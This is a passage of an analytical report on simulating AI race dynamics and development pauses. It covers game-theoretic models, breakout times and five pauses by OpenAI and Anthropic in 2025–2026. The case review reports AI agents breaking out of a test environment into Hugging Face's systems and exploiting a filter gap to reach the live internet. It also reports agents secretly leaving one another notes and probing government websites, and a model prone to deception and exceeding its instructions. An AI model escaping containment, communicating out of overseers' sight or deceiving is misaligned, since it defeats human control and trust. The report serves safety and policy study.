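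In Gan's model, racing labs finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs instead follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. If the rule may delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk is 47 percent. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose the usual 50 percent research share, so the 18 months is an input, and the finding is how much a common rule would change the outcome.

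The gap comes from what each lab counts as a loss from waiting. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard, while the common rule requires only 0.0025. Of the racing lab's 0.083, 0.075 comes from the prize, another 0.005 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the rest comes from ordinary impatience for profits. Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk over the common rule if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 21 points if it is 25 percent.

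Restraint by one lab achieves much less. If a single lab cuts its research share to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, which slows their research by about 16 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Even this response depends on the prize being large. If the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. But the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't react to a test result or a rival's pause.

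The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react at any moment. Two firms choose their speeds, and profits grow with a firm's own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the frontier is above a safety threshold that rises at speed g. (The firms' top speed is 1.) In the simplest version, the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

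(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is below 0.5, firms that start level at the safety threshold can't sustain a slowdown to the pace of safety, because either would gain by racing. If λ is above 1, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its own behavior. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain by lowering the cutoffs, which fall to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9.

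In the middle range, identical labs facing the same danger may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. The modeler therefore has to assume which equilibrium the labs are in, or run the simulation for both.

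Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when it is deployed, some time after the rival built it. In the middle range, the firms can then sustain pacing only if this lag is short enough, since a longer lag lets a cheater build a bigger lead before the other firm responds. The lag also weakens a trigger based on rivals' capability. In the 18-month scenario, a rival that deploys its models three months after building them appears to be at 0.30 when it has reached 0.5.

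### An agreement that expires

Governments have the same problem, but they could pay for inspections. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to stop capability research and continue safety research. Each would do best by advancing secretly while the other waits. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its capability research and the race resumes. Cooperation can hold as long as the inspections needed to deter cheating cost each country no more than it gains from the agreement.

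Those inspections become more expensive every month. Neither country's capability changes during the pause, but their compute keeps growing, so the time a cheating follower would need to overtake the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost when this time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, so the countries wouldn't reach an agreement even at the original monitoring cost.

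Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. When the payoffs use the takeoff scenario's own catastrophe risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At the start, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheating follower in time to make cheating unprofitable, but at that rate a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

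The benefit of a joint pause depends on whether the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both. Gan's main version assumes that it does, for example by using its AI for defense. Under this assumption, a 12-month pause lowers the global risk from 80 percent to 27 percent if both countries take part and 29 percent if only the leader does. A joint pause can continue after a leader pausing alone would have had to restart, and at 24 months the risk is 7 percent. If the follower instead goes on to finish its own dangerous takeoff, the risk after the same 24-month pause is 79 percent.

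### Pauses that end if nobody follows

A lab that can't get an agreement could pause alone for a while and see whether others join. This option came up in a November 2026 dispute between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Alexander's post "Against SURA" criticized campaigners who want worried labs to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies most concerned about safety second.

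The disagreement is mainly about what to do if both fail. Alexander wants to keep a "Plan C" available, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, use the lead for safety work, and release the AI just before less careful companies catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this amounts to openly trying to win the race.

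In a simulation, Plan C is a pause that starts late and ends just before the follower catches up. Gan's formula for the value of a month implies that a pause near the end of takeoff raises the risk if the company keeps using its newest model. Plan C therefore works only if the company can contain a very capable model while studying it.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier lab stops capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others don't pause in response. Irving also disputes that a company would agree to this more readily than to a plain pause. Irving's reason is that the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

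This adds a second condition for resuming to the pause rule. The lab resumes if its safeguards are adequate, or if W months have passed and other labs have not paused. Anthropic's current promise has a related exception, which depends on whether the company has lost its lead.

A short trial uses up only part of the lead. If the leader in the two-lab example pauses at F = 0.5 and the follower never stops, trials of one, two and three months use up 0.8, 1.7 and 2.6 months of the three-month lead at the end of takeoff. But W must also be long enough for rivals to respond. If the leader gives up after one month and the follower takes two months to decide, the follower stops just after the leader has restarted, sees the leader racing, and restarts too.

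The simulation also needs to specify what the lab can observe. Clear evidence that others have not paused would be:

- an announcement by a rival that it will continue
- an auditor's report that a rival still spends its usual share of compute on capability research
- a new model whose training began after the pause did.

A model release is weaker evidence, because the rival may have finished training the model earlier. Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose a racing rival has a 25 percent chance each month of releasing a better model, and a paused one releases nothing. If the leader starts with a 50 percent probability that the rival has paused, four months without a release raise it only to 76 percent.

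After W months, the lab will often not know whether its rivals have paused. If it resumes only on proof that they are racing, rivals gain by hiding their work. If it resumes unless they prove they have paused, the trial will almost always fail where nobody can inspect them. The second default protects the lab's lead better and is probably easier for its board to accept, but the trial is then unlikely to succeed without audited disclosure of compute. A modeler should run both defaults, since the choice may determine whether there is a lasting pause.

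### Breakout time

Even if every developer pauses, one may later defect. Breakout time is how long a defector would need to get from the permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. The idea comes from nuclear agreements such as the 2015 deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb.

A higher pause threshold shortens breakout time because the defector has less progress to make and starts with more capable AI to help with the research. The table applies Gan's equation to a defector that has a leading lab's compute and uses the usual half of it for capability research. It assumes that the danger starts at F = 0.75.

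| Level at which everyone pauses | Breakout time at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | 17.0 months | 10.5 months | 6.0 months |
| F = 0.25 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| F = 0.50 | 1.9 months | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

With inspections every three months and a month to respond, a defector who had paused at F = 0.5 could reach the danger level before anyone acted, even though that level is a quarter of the scale higher. A pause at F = 0.25 would give the inspectors enough time at first, but not after a year. The breakout argument therefore implies pausing on models that are harmless in themselves. This conflicts with Alaga and Schuett's view that the threshold for a coordinated pause should be very high to avoid needless pauses, because pausing is so disruptive.

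An agreement could instead set a minimum breakout time and adjust the permitted capability to maintain it. The permitted level would then have to fall as compute grew, and members might eventually have to delete models that the agreement once allowed. Limiting chips is less drastic, and a defector with a quarter of a leading lab's compute would need 10.4 months instead of 6.0 to get from 0.25 to 0.75. From 0.5 it would still need only 3.7 months, so chip limits are much more useful if the pause starts early.

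## Pauses that AI companies have made, 2025 to 2026

Real pauses have so far been much shorter and more partial than the simulated ones. On five occasions between May 2025 and November 2026, a dangerous result, an incident or a worry led OpenAI or Anthropic to hold something back or tighten its safeguards, though on one of those occasions nothing was stopped.

| Case | What started it | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it |
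|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Test results that couldn't rule out a dangerous capability | Nothing | Training and release, with stronger safeguards | No pause | The safeguards were ready on release day |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | An incident, then a preliminary test result | Reinforcement learning on the newest models, and some work on Astra | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks for the main part, longer for the rest | New security controls, checked one workload at a time |
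| OpenAI, September 2026 | An incident | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on weaker models, product launches | 11 days | A stated condition: a verified repair and more attack testing |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | One release | Development of later models | Permanent | Nothing; a later model took its place |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | A judgment that its standards should be higher | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | At least six weeks | A date, January at the earliest, and a standard with no published measure |

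### A pause of length zero

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model's weights. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. The protections were ready, so Anthropic turned them on and released the model the same day.

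This is how an if-then commitment works when it goes well. The length of a pause is the time by which the safeguards arrive later than the trigger, and here they weren't late. A simulation that judges a commitment by the number of months of delay it causes would score this case as zero, even though the commitment changed what the company did. (Whether Opus 4 needed the protections is a separate question, and so is whether they were strong enough.)

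In June 2025, a year before its first real pause, OpenAI also set out the extra safeguards, testing and security controls it was adding as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

### Two causes in one month

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time.

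OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. When OpenAI announced all this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the announcement gave no start date.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The dates suggest that the break-in came first. OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense on August 18, so the pause presumably began by August 4. The company reached its conclusion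 about Astra on the night of August 6. Worrying test scores could have come in a few days earlier, but a simulation in which only test results could trigger this pause would probably start it too late.

OpenAI did start a second, narrower pause because of the test result. It couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It therefore stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and safety and alignment work was due to move first.

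Forlini reported that day that Astra had met the Critical threshold, but OpenAI itself said only that it might have. The company concluded on September 1 that it had. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the model was on sale as GPT-6 Astra by September 11. The public release therefore came at most 36 days after the first warning. Most of the slowdown came before the formal finding, although the framework, read literally, puts the finding before the halt.

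### A failed assumption

OpenAI's September pause began with a training task in which an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. On September 20, the agent found a gap in the system that filters requests for web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

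This trigger was a false premise in the argument OpenAI had relied on to permit the run, not a capability score. The company first stopped the affected run. It later stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more attack testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

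The wider halt was probably shorter than that. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed several earlier incidents involving federal websites. If so, OpenAI stopped all its runs five days after stopping the first, and the full halt lasted about six days.

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the promised form, because the halt was broad and, before it ended, OpenAI announced a condition for resuming. The condition still left much to judgment, though. OpenAI also told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and a program can't check whether a company is confident. Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI described rigorous safety cases as a goal it was still working towards, and doubted that they could yet match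 those for aviation or nuclear power.

### A model that failed, and a model that had to wait

During that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

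OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra but went on developing successors. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The cancellation is easy to confuse with the September pause because both happened in the same week. During the pause, OpenAI stopped training its best models but still launched two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). A simulation that treats the cancellation as a research pause would show a delay to takeoff that may not have happened.

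Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest of the five to express as a rule. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred.

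So a judgment started the delay, but that judgment was based partly on something observable, the speed of AI progress. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. A modeler could make the chance of a pause rise with the speed of progress, dF/dt, instead of with F. The delay applies to only one stage of development, so Lifland estimated its effect on dangerous capabilities at a few days.

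In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause. Anthropic did not treat OpenAI's incident as a trigger for itself, which is a small piece of evidence on how rivals respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, but OpenAI made both of its pauses on its own.

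### How well does a threshold rule fit?

None of the five cases followed the simple rule, in which a test score stops all capability research until a stated safeguard is in place.

Test results mattered in three of the pauses. In May 2025 and August 2026, the tests failed to rule something out, which supports the version of the rule in which a company pauses unless the tests clear the model. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests measured how the model tends to behave, not what it can do. Incidents started the September pause and probably the main part of the August one, and a judgment started Anthropic's delay.

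The endings fit the rule somewhat better. OpenAI tied the end of both its training pauses to security work, though it published no measure of how much would be enough. Only Anthropic gave a date, and it said its pause would last at least until then.

A defender of threshold rules could reasonably reply that these were mild cases. The companies mostly acted before a model had crossed a research threshold, and stopping only the unsafe work is sensible if safeguards are nearly ready. The Critical threshold was also useful in August because it gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security and tell the public before it was sure. But a takeoff simulation usually starts at about the level these companies have reached, so its first few pauses should look more like these than like a year-long halt.

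### What is missing from the record

Five cases at two companies are too few to estimate how often a pause happens or how long it lasts. The companies also wrote most of the evidence. For example, measuring a delay requires knowing the original schedule, and only Anthropic knows what its schedule was. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead. The reply is reasonable, but a modeler can't use it to determine how much of the six weeks was a real change of plan.

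A bigger problem is that nobody can list the times when a company should have paused and didn't. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months before the break-in without employees knowing. Condon describes incidents from the summer that OpenAI disclosed only in late September. The evaluator Transluce found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time. Other incidents may not have come to light, and a company can't announce that a model has passed a threshold if nobody there has noticed.

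The same is true of disobedience, since a company that overrides its own rule has no reason to publicize it. Five announced cases therefore tell us almost nothing about the probability that a developer complies. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company shouldn't be making such a decision alone. Because of this objection, a simulation should still include the chance of an override, however well the companies behaved in these cases.

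### Adding incidents to the rule

The most important change is the addition of incidents as a second trigger. An incident can start a pause even when every test score is too low, which gives some protection against a bias shared by the tests.

One way to add them is to assume that small, recognizable incidents have the same causes as catastrophes and are more common. If they are κ times as common, and the company notices a share d of them, then

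chance of an incident pause in a month = 1 − exp(−κ × d × state hazard)

Nobody has measured κ. If it is 20 and the company notices every incident, the state hazards in Gan's 18-month scenario give the company about an 80 percent chance of noticing at least one by month 12, when F is only 0.29. If the company notices one incident in four, the chance falls to about a third. Better monitoring therefore makes pauses come earlier, even if the capability tests stay the same. The modeler should also add a delay of between an hour and several months from an incident to its discovery.

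The delay between discovering a problem and halting work depends on how much has to stop. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If staff can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. The decision to pause a single training run can therefore come about an hour after the activity is flagged. Events in September suggest that the delay is several days when everything has to stop at once.

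To model the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the simulation needs another trigger, based on alignment tests. Capability alone doesn't explain that model's failure, since a later model in the same series was released. The simulation could draw an alignment result for each new model, with the chance of failure depending on safety knowledge. A failure would block that model's release while research continues.

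### Partial pauses and uncertain lengths

In Gan's equation, a partial pause that removes a fraction q of the compute for capability research changes x to x × (1 − q). Under the square-root rule, a two-week pause that stops half of this compute delays research by about four days. The delay is even shorter if staff move the idle compute to runs that are still allowed. OpenAI hasn't published q for either of its pauses, so a modeler should try the whole range.

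The freed compute may not go to safety research either. When Siddiqui wrote in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its compute. A company that short of compute has an obvious commercial use for idle chips. In Gan's model, a late pause becomes harmful sooner if chips are used that way.

The lengths of the pauses are even less certain than their sizes. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and Anthropic's delay will last at least 42. If we assume that pauses end at a constant daily rate, these figures give an average of about 34 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 days to nine months. This estimate also combines quite different kinds of pause and leaves out OpenAI's largest run, because the length of its hold is unknown. The calculation is mainly useful as a warning against using a single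 fixed pause length in a simulation.

It is better to separate the pauses by what has to happen before they end. After an incident, the company has to repair a particular fault, so the modeler can sample a repair time of days or weeks. After an AI model crosses a capability threshold, the company needs safeguards that may not exist yet, so the pause should last until safety knowledge is high enough. A repair shouldn't add much to safety knowledge, because it mostly restores a protection the company thought it already had.

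Repairs of this kind barely change the date of takeoff. In the 18-month scenario, stopping all capability research for 11 days delays the end of takeoff by four days if the pause happens at the start, and by nine days if it happens at F = 0.5. But OpenAI said it expects to have to "hit pause" again, and the delays from several short pauses in one run would add up.

The safeguards that a company adds during a pause can delay takeoff more than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If that applied to all research compute in Gan's scenario, research would run about 9 percent slower from then on, and takeoff would end a month later. A complete two-week halt at the start would delay the end of takeoff by five days. The real overhead is smaller because the monitoring doesn't cover all research, and OpenAI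 says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Still, a simulation that returns research to full speed on the day a pause ends may leave out most of the delay.
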